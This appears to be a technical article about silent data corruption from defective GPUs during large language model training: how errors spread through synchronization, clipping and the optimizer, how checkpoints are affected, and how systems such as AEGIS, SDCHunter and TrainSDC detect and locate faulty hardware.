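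ByteDance's tests of individual GPUs showed that the size of errors also varies greatly between devices. A measurement over 2,500 steps can easily miss rare large errors. If a node makes one every 10,000 steps on average, the chance of seeing none is 78%.

Finally, a small error can have a large effect if training is already unstable. The fine-tuning spikes occurred on nodes whose gradient errors during pre-training were at most 2%. But the researchers did not measure gradient errors during fine-tuning, so a rare large error could also have caused those spikes.

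### What injected faults can and cannot show

Injecting faults lets researchers change one thing at a time, which is hardly possible with a real defect. For instance, the Berlin researchers injected the same fault at different rates and found good evidence that frequency matters. A fault in every step raised the loss from 4.30 to 7.38, a fault in one of ten steps raised it to 4.77, and a fault in one of a thousand had no measurable effect.

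But injection cannot show how often real GPUs reach these rates, because the researchers choose the rates. In *LLM-PRISM*, 57% to 76% of runs were unchanged under a chosen mix of faults. A mix with more frequent errors would have lowered that share, so it is not the probability that a real job survives a defective GPU.

An injected fault also occurs whenever the software calls for it, whereas errors from faulty hardware can depend on how the node is used. Node 14 made fewer errors when the researchers checked its results more often, and another node began to make errors only with wider layers. The two recent injection studies used models with at most 1.3 billion weights, so their results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

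## How synchronization spreads the error to every machine

A wrong gradient stays on the defective GPU only until the next all-reduce. After that, every replica has used it to update its weights.

### One wrong gradient among N

If one of N replicas contributes a gradient that is wrong by e, the average shifts by e/N, and the simplest optimizer computes

w_new = w_old − ηḡ − ηe/N

The last term is the same on every replica. Dividing by N makes the error smaller, but no replica has the correct new weights. In the next step, all N replicas compute their gradients from the shifted weights, even if the defective GPU works correctly from then on. If the same error recurs in t steps, the shifts add up to tηe/N. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so their total grows roughly as √t.

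Averaging makes small errors almost negligible. The worst gradient error on the 15 defective nodes was 5.1%. If one of 1,000 replicas had such an error, and the average gradient were about as large as that replica's own, the average would be off by only 0.005%.

Some errors are large enough to matter even after they are divided by the number of replicas. Lei and colleagues describe a job with around 10,000 GPUs in which a defective GPU caused clear spikes in the gradient norm and the loss. The spikes disappeared after ByteDance removed the GPU and resumed training. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine whose faulty arithmetic raised the gradient norm of the whole job to about a million. In a job with 100 replicas, one replica would need an error of about a hundred million to have this effect. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs,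 which Poolside attributes to smaller activations in those runs.

### Clipping and Adam with 1,000 replicas

Take 1,000 replicas, an average gradient with norm 1 and a clipping threshold of 1. On one replica, a fault turns one entry of the gradient into 10⁶. The averaged entry is 10⁶ / 1,000 = 10³. This entry is so much larger than the others that the norm is also about 10³, and clipping divides the whole gradient by about a thousand. The wrong entry becomes 1, while the correct entries shrink to a thousandth of their proper size. The outcome depends strongly on the size of the error:

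| Wrong entry on one replica | The entry after averaging | Gradient norm | Healthy gradient left after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.41 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10.05 | 10% |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10²³ | 10²⁰ | Infinity, in 32-bit arithmetic | 0% |

With more replicas, an error has to be larger to do the same damage. But a bad step also wastes more work, because clipping shrinks every replica's contribution. A defect that ruins one step in ten wastes about as much computation as switching off a tenth of the cluster.

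The error also stays in Adam's running averages. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the affected weight's average of squared gradients, v, jumps to 0.05 × 1² = 0.05. The weight moves by about 5.8η in total as the error fades from m, the average of past gradients. After that it learns too slowly until v has returned to normal. If the normal value is 10⁻⁶, this takes

ln(0.05 / 10⁻⁶) / −ln(0.95) ≈ 210 steps

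A normal value of 10⁻⁶ fits a model with a million weights, because when a gradient of norm 1 is spread evenly over a million entries, the square of each entry is 10⁻⁶. For a model with 405 billion weights, like Llama 3, the normal value would be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², and returning to it would take about 460 steps.

One slow weight hardly matters in a large model, but real faults often corrupt many gradients at once. If 4,096 entries are equally wrong, clipping reduces each to about 1/64. In the model with a million weights, v then returns to normal in about 50 steps. A wider error therefore affects more weights, but for a shorter time.

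The other weights still change during the bad step, although their new gradients are close to zero. For each of them, the momentum m keeps 90% of its old value and √v keeps 97%, so the weight moves about 92% as far as usual, in the direction set by earlier batches. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* calls this a momentum-only update and warns that it could discard the work of thousands of devices for that step. The researchers inferred this from the formulas and did not observe it at that scale, since they trained on only one GPU.

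### Infinity and NaN

Averaging spreads a single infinity or NaN from one replica to every other replica. Infinity divided by 1,000 is still infinity, and NaN plus any number is NaN.

If the corrupted gradient entry is NaN, the gradient norm is NaN. Clipping multiplies every gradient by a factor calculated from the norm, so all gradients become NaN, and one update turns every weight on every replica into NaN. If the entry is infinity, the norm is infinite and the factor is zero. The finite gradients become zero, but zero times infinity is NaN, so one weight becomes NaN on every replica. The next forward pass can spread the NaN to the rest of the model.

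A finite error of 10²³ is less harmful than infinity or NaN, because clipping turns the whole gradient into zeros and the job loses one step. Software can also limit the damage from infinity and NaN to one step by checking the averaged gradient for them before the update. But after the all-reduce, all replicas have the same NaN, so finding its source requires checking each replica's own gradient.

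### Where the error enters

In ordinary data-parallel training, all replicas should have exactly the same weights after each update, so a disagreement points to an error. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, describe how they used this at Adept, an AI company. At regular intervals, each machine computed a signature of its weights and optimizer data, and the machines compared these signatures by exchanging a few bytes. The check costs little, but many errors leave the replicas in perfect agreement:

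| Where the error occurs | Which replicas get wrong weights | Would comparing weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation shared within a tensor-parallel group | All, with the same error | No |
| Gradient on one replica, before the all-reduce | All, with the same error | No |
| Partial sum during the all-reduce | All, with the same error | No |
| Finished sum, while machines pass on copies | Those that receive a wrong copy | Yes |
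| Optimizer update on one replica | That replica | Yes |
| Optimizer update of a slice that others then copy | All that receive the slice | No |

Within a tensor-parallel group, an all-reduce adds the GPUs' partial results rather than averaging them, so an error in one keeps its full size. If four GPUs should contribute 3, 5, −2 and 4, the sum is 10. If the third contributes 200 instead, all four continue with 212. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* measures errors in individual blocks by comparing results before this step, so that wrong values from one accelerator do not reach the others. During training, the wrong activation can distort the gradients on all four GPUs. The all-reduce between replicas then averages these gradients with those from healthy replicas, and all replicas apply the same wrong update.

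Errors during the all-reduce between replicas are more complicated. In a common version, the ring all-reduce, the machines form a circle and divide the gradient into chunks. For each chunk, the machines pass a partial sum around the circle, each adding its own values. They then pass the finished sum around until every machine has a copy.

Suppose three machines hold the values 2, 3 and 4. The first sends 2, the second adds 3 and sends 5, and the third adds 4 and gets 9. If the second machine computes 7 instead of 5, the final sum is 11. All three machines receive 11, so their weights still match.

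An error in the second phase leaves the machines with different values. With nine machines, the finished sum needs eight transfers to reach them all. If the value changes during the sixth transfer, the last three machines get the wrong value and the other six have the right one.

Elsen and colleagues expected that an occasional machine would have a different signature from the rest, but in one case a third of the machines shared one signature and two-thirds shared another. The same error is very unlikely to have occurred independently on so many machines, but a single error while the machines passed on the finished sum would produce exactly this split. They could not tell which group was right. A majority vote would not have settled it, because a value that changes early in the circle reaches most of the machines. If every transfer is equally likely to fail, the wrong group is in the majority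 about half the time.

An error in the optimizer update can leave one replica with different weights from the others. If it has w + d instead of w, it still applies the same gradient as the others in the next step, so with the simplest optimizer the difference d remains. The replica also computes its next gradients from the wrong weights, which slightly distorts the average for every replica. Comparing weights across replicas reveals even a tiny difference. Poolside made such a comparison and found a software bug that left one replica with 64-bit versions of Adam's β factors while the others used 32-bit ones.

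Many jobs save memory by splitting the optimizer state across replicas. Each GPU then updates only one slice of the weights and sends the updated slice to the others. If a GPU makes an error in its update, the others copy the full error, which is not divided by N. Comparing the copies does not reveal the error because they all match. Some jobs also split the weights and keep only one copy of each, and Elsen and colleagues point out that these jobs have no copies to compare.

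Poolside splits the data only within a replica and has several replicas each compute the full update. This uses more memory than splitting everything, but it lets Poolside compare the replicas to detect errors. Poolside also uses the Muon optimizer, which multiplies matrices and so needs more arithmetic per update than Adam. Each replica repeats these multiplications, so a defective GPU has more chances to produce weights that differ from the others.

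Comparing weights across replicas misses wrong gradients, because synchronization gives every replica the same ones. The gradient norm of about a million at Poolside, for example, would by itself have left all replicas in agreement. The comparison is still useful, perhaps because a defective GPU can make errors at several points in a step. Elsen and colleagues expect that hardware that causes undetectable errors will usually cause detectable ones too. This argument is weaker for a defect that affects only one type of operation that the optimizer never uses, such as attention.

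### Corrupted checkpoints

Even if engineers have replaced the defective GPU, restarting from a checkpoint saved after the error brings back the shifted weights and distorted running averages. They need to restart from a checkpoint saved before the error.

Restarting can also hide a disagreement between replicas. Poolside saves its checkpoints from a single replica, and after a restart one replica reads the checkpoint and sends the weights to the rest. This normally repairs a replica that had diverged. But if the checkpoint came from the diverged replica, all replicas receive its wrong weights, and comparing replicas no longer reveals the error.

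Zheng and colleagues estimate what corrupted checkpoints and the search for the cause cost, depending on how often a defect visibly changes the loss. They give the costs as a share of a full training run:

| Steps with a visible error | Expected steps until one occurs | Corrupted checkpoints | Cost of retraining | Cost of debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
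| 10% | 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 100 | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.510% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.510% | 290% |

A rarer error can waste more computation because engineers find it later and need longer to reproduce it. Engineers usually debug by rerunning the software until the error recurs, so an error that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much computation to debug. In the last row, finding one defective GPU takes as much computation as training almost three complete models.

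The retraining estimates are less convincing. The first three rows fit a fixed overhead of 0.01% plus 0.001% per step. The same formula would give about 1% and 10% for the last two rows, but the table lists 1.510% for both, even though ten times as many checkpoints may be corrupted in the last row. Zheng and colleagues call the estimates optimistic and write that the real overhead is much higher.

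The table also measures the resources used in the response, not the damage to the model. A defect that visibly disturbs one step in 10,000 may do little harm, and most of the resources are used because operators don't know which checkpoints are sound. Elsen and colleagues go back to a checkpoint old enough that they feel certain it is clean. After removing its faulty machine, Poolside continued training "through a short correction period". This seems reasonable after a brief fault, because clipping limits the update and Adam's averages recover within a few hundred steps. It is riskier if the weights may have drifted for thousands of steps, as they did on the defective nodes while the loss looked normal.

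### Can the network corrupt data?

Lei and colleagues, who saw no corruption from communication, credit the layers of error checking on the connections between GPUs.

Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Their checks mostly tested whether a GPU had computed correctly from the inputs it had. If a number changes on its way to a GPU, repeating the calculation with the changed number gives the same result, so such a check would miss the error. Even if the checks had been equally good at finding all kinds of errors, finding no communication errors in 18 incidents would be compatible with a true share of up to 15%. The matching losses from ByteDance's repeated training tasks are better evidence. The 15 defective nodes in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* also passed communication stress tests, so their errors probably came from elsewhere.

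The split between two signatures at Adept is the clearest published case of data changing between machines during training. A faulty cable or switch could have caused it, but so could a machine that stored or copied the finished sum incorrectly, since each machine stores the sum before passing it on.

Checks on the connections also cannot catch addition errors in an all-reduce, because they confirm only that a message arrived as the sender sent it. If a GPU adds two gradients incorrectly and sends the result, the message passes every check. Zheng and colleagues mention newer hardware in which the switches add the gradients. Like a wrong partial sum from a GPU, an arithmetic error in such a switch would give all replicas the same wrong result.

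*Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, studies replicas that receive different results because of silent hardware or network errors. These differences accumulate because ordinary data-parallel training never resets the weights to a common value. The paper's method, PAFT, synchronizes the weights periodically, and more often when the replicas have drifted further apart. In tests with an image model and two language models, training recovered from many of these errors. However, PAFT bases the synchronization frequency on differences between replicas, and a wrong gradient that enters before the all-reduce creates no such differences.

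Lost data is a separate problem from corrupted data, because the receiver can notice that a packet is missing and allow for it, whereas a packet with a wrong number in it looks normal. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) explains that training software relies on connections that confirm each packet and resend any that go missing. These steps take time, so the paper proposes a method that works without them and limits how far the replicas drift apart.

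### Synchronizing less often

Some developers synchronize less often because their machines are far apart or have slow connections. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, 2026) describes DiLoCo-style training, in which groups of machines train separately and synchronize only occasionally. An error then stays within its group until the next synchronization.

Synchronizing groups of machines less often than every step can reduce the damage considerably, because each group clips its own gradients. Suppose there are eight groups and the gradient entry of 10⁶ occurs in one of them. That group loses a step, and the affected weight moves by about 5.8η in total. If the groups later average their weights, the shift falls to about 0.7η. The other seven groups don't lose a step, whereas all eight would have lost it with an all-reduce in every step.

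The disadvantage is that a lasting defect can distort a group's training for hundreds of steps before the other groups contribute anything. Comparing weights between groups doesn't expose the defect in the meantime, because the groups train on different data and their weights should differ. A NaN would still reach every group at the next synchronization unless the affected group detected it first.

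The spread also depends on whether the groups share Adam's running averages. *DES-LOC* (Iacob, Sani et al., 2026) synchronizes these averages and the weights at separate intervals. If v jumps to 0.05 in one group and is not shared, only that group's copy of the weight learns slowly. If all eight groups average v immediately, each gets about 0.006. Because v shrinks exponentially, this takes about 170 steps to fall to 10⁻⁶, compared with 210 for the original 0.05, so averaging spreads most of the delay to every group.

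*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, 2026) combines DiLoCo with gossip, in which each worker exchanges data with only some of the others. If eight workers average their weights in pairs, an error d on one of them becomes d/2 on two workers, then d/4 on four and d/8 on all eight. The error still reaches every worker, but it takes three rounds instead of one, which leaves more time to stop it. In tests on models with up to about a billion weights, the method was more robust to failures than ordinary DiLoCo. This does not show that it limits silent corruption, because a method can tolerate workers that stop responding and still accept wrong values from workers that keep running.

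## How operators detect corruption and find the defective GPU

After an all-reduce, every replica may have the same wrong weights, so comparing weights across replicas often doesn't reveal the corruption. Operators have to test individual GPUs outside training, check calculations during training, or replay part of a job and compare the results.

### Offline tests

To test a GPU offline, operators take it out of production and run calculations with known results on it. NVIDIA supplies a set of such tests called Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD). GPU-Burn, a publicly available program, puts a GPU under heavy load with large matrix multiplications. *Gemini* mentions that Google also runs scanners on idle machines and on hot standbys, which are spares kept ready to replace failed machines.

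Three studies from ByteDance disagree about how many defective GPUs these tests find:

| Study | Test | Share of defective GPUs found |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | EUD | 70% |
| Lei and colleagues | The vendor's diagnostics | 25% (2 of 8 machines) |
| Zheng and colleagues | NVIDIA's hardware tools | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn | 20% |

Lei and colleagues attribute their low figure to earlier screening. All eight of their machines had passed strict stress tests before entering service, so the defects that such tests easily catch were already gone. Suppose a test finds 70 of 100 defective GPUs and the other 30 go into service. If the test never uses the inputs that trigger those 30 defects, repeating it finds none of them. If it missed them by chance, repeating it finds about 21, or 70%. A result of 25% or 30% falls between these two cases, though defects that develop after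 the screening would raise it.

The explanation is plausible, but the figures are too rough to confirm it. Two out of eight is compatible with a true share from 3% to 65%. Wan and colleagues do not say how many GPUs their 70% comes from or whether those GPUs had already passed other tests. All the figures also leave out defective GPUs that no method has found, so the true shares are probably lower.

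Offline tests are slow too. A thorough run takes hours per GPU, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind a single error. EUD also once removed the clock-frequency lock that engineers had set, and the GPU then ran more slowly than it should have.

ByteDance also has a test that is closer to real training. Each machine sets up a small model with the same structure as the job's model, loads fixed weights and performs one training step on a fixed input. All healthy machines should produce the same bits. The test uses the same types of operation as the job, but it can miss a defect that only certain numbers trigger.

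### Checking a matrix product with a checksum

Lei and colleagues check calculations inside the job so that they can test the numbers that occur in real training. Their system, AEGIS, found the 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. It first flags suspicious results with a check that needs little compute, and later confirms or dismisses each one with a check that needs more.

For matrix products, the cheap check is a checksum. Let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Then

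(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side multiplies the matrices and adds up the rows of the result. The right side adds up the rows of B first and multiplies A by these sums. For example, with rows separated by semicolons:

A = (1 2; 3 4)

B = (5 6; 7 8)

AB = (19 22; 43 50)

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a defective GPU computes 58 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 101, which doesn't match 93.

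The check takes little computation. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the right side, A(B**1**), takes only about 17 million. The check can miss errors that cancel out, such as one number in a row that is 8 too high and another that is 8 too low.

### Why rounding hides errors

The two sides match exactly only in exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so rounding can change a result in this range by up to 1. In a row of 4,096 such results, the rounding errors partly cancel, but they typically add up to around 37, so a fault that changed one number by 8 would not stand out.

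AEGIS therefore computes its checksum from the float32 (FP32) sums that the GPU later rounds to bfloat16. Float32 keeps 16 more binary digits, so the rounding error in each result is about 65,000 times smaller and an error of 8 is obvious.

Lei and colleagues tested the difference by adding errors of various sizes. They measured each error relative to the typical float32 discrepancy of the operation in question:

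| Size of the error | Found with bfloat16 checksums | Found with float32 checksums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

This may explain why *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found matrix checksums unreliable and recommended recomputation instead. In production, Lei and colleagues never located an incident using bfloat16 checksums. The float32 version has a small gap because it can't detect an error in the final rounding or in storing the result.

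Even float32 checksums never match perfectly, so AEGIS needs a threshold. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) measured normal discrepancies on one older GPU model and warns against using its values for other hardware. When a discrepancy exceeds the threshold during training, AEGIS raises the threshold, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a quiet period. Integer arithmetic has no rounding errors, so its checksums need no threshold. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes such a check, which can also identify which number is wrong and by how much. However, a fault in the checking calculation can cause a false alarm, and most training uses floating-point numbers rather than integers.

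### A shortcut for attention

Attention involves several matrix products, and AEGIS checks many of them at once. The output O is a weighted average of the values V that the tokens contribute, or O = PV, where each row of P contains one token's attention weights. Let dO and dV be the derivatives of the loss with respect to O and V. The backward pass computes

dV = PᵀdO

Softmax makes each row of P add up to 1, so adding up the entries of dV over all tokens gives the same result as adding up those of dO:

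**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀdO

Suppose there are two tokens. The first has attention weights 1 and 0, the second has 0.25 and 0.75, and dO is (4, 8). Then dV is (1 × 4 + 0.25 × 8, 0 × 4 + 0.75 × 8) = (6, 6). The entries of dO and the entries of dV both add up to 12. If the GPU computes 0.95 instead of 0.75, dV becomes (6, 7.6), which adds up to 13.6 and no longer matches dO.

The check also covers part of the forward pass. To save memory, the FlashAttention kernel stores only the total it needs to normalize each row, and computes the attention weights P again in the backward pass. If either pass gets a score wrong, the stored total no longer matches the weights, and the row doesn't add up to 1. The check misses errors that were already in the inputs to both passes, because the two passes then agree. It also doesn't test the weighted average PV.

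### Comparing recomputed activations

To save memory, training software often deletes activations after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. On healthy hardware with deterministic software, both calculations give the same bits, so AEGIS can check for errors with little extra arithmetic.

AEGIS computes a signature each time by combining all the numbers with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, the numbers 0110 and 1010 have the signature 1100. If an error turns the second number into 1011, the signature becomes 1101. For a chain of operations, AEGIS compares only the final results, since an error earlier in the chain should change those too.

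XOR signatures can miss errors that flip the same bit in an even number of values. For example, 0110 and 1010 have the signature 1100. If the last bit of each flips, they become 0111 and 1011, and the signature is still 1100. Real defects often affect the same bits in several neighbouring values, so signatures may miss them more often than they would miss random errors.

### Confirmation in idle time

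A mismatch between two signatures confirms an error, but a suspicious checksum could be due to rounding, so AEGIS repeats the calculation and compares the results bit by bit. For most matrix products, it saves only the row with the largest discrepancy and the input row that produced it, because the weights are still in memory.

With pipeline parallelism, GPUs often wait for results from other stages. AEGIS runs its confirmations during these gaps and reserves a little time at the end of each step for any that remain. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, the full checks slowed training by 2.35% on average, or by 1.61% without the checks for weight gradients. In production, Lei and colleagues applied the checksums to only a sample of operations, which reduced the overhead to 0.86%. On a 10,000-GPU job, that overhead equals the work of 86 GPUs.

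The repeat appears to run on the same GPU, so if a defect produces the same wrong result twice, the results match and AEGIS classifies the error as rounding. The signatures have the same weakness. A repeat may still expose the defect if it runs on a different, healthy part of the chip. Lei and colleagues report that every incident they observed was non-deterministic, but this may be partly because AEGIS is bad at detecting deterministic errors.

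### What AEGIS found

Signatures of recomputed activations detected 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and the warnings based on them detected the other six. These counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because AEGIS used checksums only on a sample and signatures cover more types of operation, including normalization.

The warnings serve as a third check. At the end of each step, AEGIS compares each GPU's checksum discrepancies with those from the same operation in other replicas. It raises a warning if a discrepancy is far above the 90th percentile, for example by a factor of a million. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs whose faults engineers could reproduce. Six came from the suspicious GPU in which offline tests found no fault. Three occurred on different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. Lei and colleagues do not explain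 the remaining warning.

AEGIS also caught a software bug. The training software had read invalid input and written data outside the memory reserved for it, so a recomputed result did not match the original. Automatically removing the GPU after this alarm would have taken a healthy device out of service without fixing the bug.

AEGIS is known to have missed one defective GPU, whose error occurred outside the model's main layers, where AEGIS had no checks. In a separate test on eight machines with earlier incidents, AEGIS found all eight within ten runs each. None of its four types of check found all eight, and three machines each triggered only one type. Lei and colleagues do not say whether ByteDance had first discovered these machines using AEGIS. If it had, the result is less impressive.

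### Making training repeatable

AEGIS relies on individual operations giving the same bits each time. To replay whole training steps, operators need the entire job, including communication, to be bit-for-bit reproducible. This is difficult because the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258.

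Zheng and colleagues describe three sources of such differences. Some GPU kernels add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Communication software changes how it combines gradients when a connection fails or slows down. Software often chooses different kernels when the number of GPUs changes. In one test, switching from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

ByteDance therefore fixes the order of operations. It turns off automatic searches for the fastest kernel, uses a fixed method for each all-reduce, and has rewritten some kernels so they always add in the same order. Training can still shuffle data and make other random choices, as long as the software can reproduce them from the same checkpoint.

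Engineers leave these settings on throughout production training because, if they turned them on only after an anomaly, the replay would use different kernels from the original run and might not trigger the defect. At ByteDance, deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. It may slow training more at companies that don't have their own deterministic versions of fast kernels.

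### Narrowing the search with two replays

The replay test that Wan and colleagues use as a last resort divides the machines into groups in two different ways.

Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first replay, each group contains four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. In the second, each group contains the machines whose numbers have the same remainder when divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 gives a wrong result. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups, so it must be the defective one.

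This method works only if the defect causes an error in both replays. If each replay has a 50% chance of triggering the error, both will do so only a quarter of the time. The method also assumes that only one machine is defective, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. If machines 13 and 20 were both defective, the healthy machine 14 would also be suspected, because it would share a group with machine 13 in one replay and machine 20 in the other.

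In ByteDance's procedure, each group of machines runs a version of the job with fewer replicas and fewer layers. This saves time, but the replay may not reproduce the values that triggered the error. Across NaN cases in two large jobs, the whole procedure took 71 minutes on average and at most two hours.

### SDCHunter

After a visible problem such as a loss spike or a crash, Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, replays the job with its original model and data. It loads a recent checkpoint, splits the cluster and its replicas in half, and trains both halves on the same data. On healthy hardware, every replica in one half should match its counterpart in the other.

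SDCHunter compares signatures where one pipeline stage passes its results to the next. Computing signatures only at these points is fast, while computing them after every kernel would make training almost eight times slower. The first mismatch is the most informative, because the next all-reduce spreads the error to every replica in the same half.

A mismatch between two replicas does not show which is wrong. If there is no majority, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare healthy machines to identify the faulty replica. It then removes that replica's machines, and training resumes on the rest. This first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and the job is running again within an hour.

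In the second phase, which runs outside the job, SDCHunter replays the suspicious step on the machines it removed and on a healthy group, and compares signatures layer by layer. The first tensor that differs identifies the kernel that produced it and the GPU that ran the kernel. Engineers then replay the calculation many times on that GPU to confirm the defect.

By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. They also compared it with other methods by changing tensor values during training:

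| Method | Injected faults found | Average delay in steps | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Watching the gradient norm | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on optimizer values (He and colleagues) | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Comparing all tensors in full | 100% | 0 | More than 1,000% |

SDCHunter's overhead stayed below 4% in all tests, which used up to 512 GPUs. This overhead applies only to the replay, not to all of training, because SDCHunter runs only after an anomaly. The cluster loses more compute by doing no useful training during the first phase, which could use up to 10,000 GPU-hours for a job on 10,000 GPUs.

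Zheng and colleagues also report that SDCHunter covers 100% of defective GPUs in real cases, but they counted only GPUs with confirmed defects, and SDCHunter is one of the ways they confirm them. The 91% is more meaningful, although real errors may not occur on command as injected ones do. If a defect affects 1% of steps at random, replaying 100 steps has a 63% chance of revealing it. If it affects 0.1% of steps, the chance is less than 10%.

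For the same reason, it is unclear how ByteDance confirmed its rarest defects. Zheng and colleagues say confirmation takes less than an hour, but an error that occurs once in a hundred million replays could take days to reproduce.

SDCHunter assumes that at least one of the replicas it compares is healthy. If several are defective, it can identify each of them as long as they do not all produce the same wrong signature. If every replica is wrong in the same way, it finds no mismatch, and engineers have to use known-good machines. Independent hardware defects are unlikely to cause this, because two GPUs would have to produce exactly the same error at the same time.

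### Google's repeated steps

Google's system for Gemini 2.5 automatically repeats any training step whose metrics look suspicious and compares checksums from each device to find the source of the error.

*Gemini 2.5* reports that the system repeated about 0.25% of steps after an alarm, and that only 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error. This many false alarms is acceptable because each one wastes little time. If a repeat takes as long as an ordinary step, all of them together add about 0.25% to the training time. An operator who stopped the job or removed a machine after every alarm would need far fewer false alarms.

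Google has not published which metrics it uses or where it sets the thresholds. A repeat on the same chips would not detect a defect that makes exactly the same error both times.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* proposes a check that works even when no metric looks suspicious. In each step, an extra replica repeats the work of a different ordinary replica and compares the gradients. In a job with 80 replicas, this would require 1.25% more hardware. The check would detect even small errors, including those that a defective GPU repeats exactly, because the second calculation runs on other hardware. But it would check each replica in only one of 80 steps. If a defect causes an error once in 10,000 steps, the extra replica would need 800,000 steps on average to catch one.

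### TrainSDC

A newer proposal, *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applies different checks to different parts of the model. The researchers first injected faults into small language models to see which faults did lasting damage. The most persistent damage in the forward pass came from errors in the queries and keys, the two sets of numbers attention uses to compute its scores. These errors hardly affected the loss at first, so watching the loss would not reveal them.

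TrainSDC computes all queries and keys twice and compares the signatures of the two results. Each result has two signatures, one of which takes each number's position into account, which makes identical bit flips less likely to cancel out.

For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC uses a check that requires less computation. Each block of a layer adds its output to a running total for each token, and TrainSDC measures how much this changes the total's average size. It compares the change on each GPU with the median change on the other GPUs. If one GPU is an outlier, the system discards the step's gradients and repeats the step.

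The researchers tested this on two models with about a billion weights or fewer, using six GPUs. The share of forward-pass faults that TrainSDC detected depended strongly on how many numbers each fault corrupted:

| Numbers corrupted | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

It detected every fault in the queries and keys but missed every fault in the attention scores and weights, because these come after the recomputed part and the second check does not pick up the effects of faults there. Detection can therefore depend more on a fault's position than on its size.

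Only one false alarm occurred in 1,628 steps without faults, partly because of the chosen threshold. At its most sensitive setting, the second check found all 96 test faults in the Llama model but also flagged 16.5% of steps without faults. At the chosen setting, it found 35% of the small faults and 85% of the large ones, with no false alarms in 200 steps.

The false alarm rate per step may be higher in larger jobs, where more GPUs can stand out by chance. One false alarm in 1,628 steps on six GPUs is one per 9,768 GPU-steps. At the same rate per GPU, a job with 6,000 GPUs would have a false alarm in almost half of its steps. Xia and colleagues would then have to raise the threshold and would miss more small errors. A single false alarm is a weak basis for this estimate, but the estimate shows that results from six GPUs are poor evidence of how detection would work on a cluster of thousands.

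TrainSDC makes errors in the backward pass less harmful instead of trying to detect them. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent field 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the bit of weight 16 from 0 to 1 makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the exponent field is 122, or 01111010. The same bit is now 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does much less damage. Scaling does not protect the top exponent bit, which is 0 in every number smaller than 2.

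Together, the three measures slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on the Qwen model. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training diverged, while protected training ended with a loss less than 0.001 above normal. The faults were transient, and the researchers switched them off during the repeated step, but a defective GPU could make another error then.

### Finding a safe checkpoint

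After removing the defective GPU, engineers still need a checkpoint from before the error. *SCOUT* (2026), another system that compares replays between groups of machines, treats each new checkpoint as a candidate and marks it as verified only after replays have found no corruption. If SCOUT confirms silent corruption, training restarts from the verified checkpoint, even if this loses more work than restarting from the newest one.

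A verified checkpoint can still contain errors from steps that SCOUT did not replay. More frequent replays reduce this risk but take more time away from training.

### What each method can miss

The methods differ mainly in what prompts a check and what they compare the result with:

| Method | When it checks | What it compares with | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Before or between jobs | Known results | Rare errors and those that need the job's own data |
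| AEGIS checksums | During training, on a sample of operations | A second calculation, probably on the same GPU | Errors outside the sample, hidden by rounding, or repeated exactly |
| AEGIS signatures | Whenever the software recomputes activations | The first calculation on the same GPU | Repeated errors and those in other operations |
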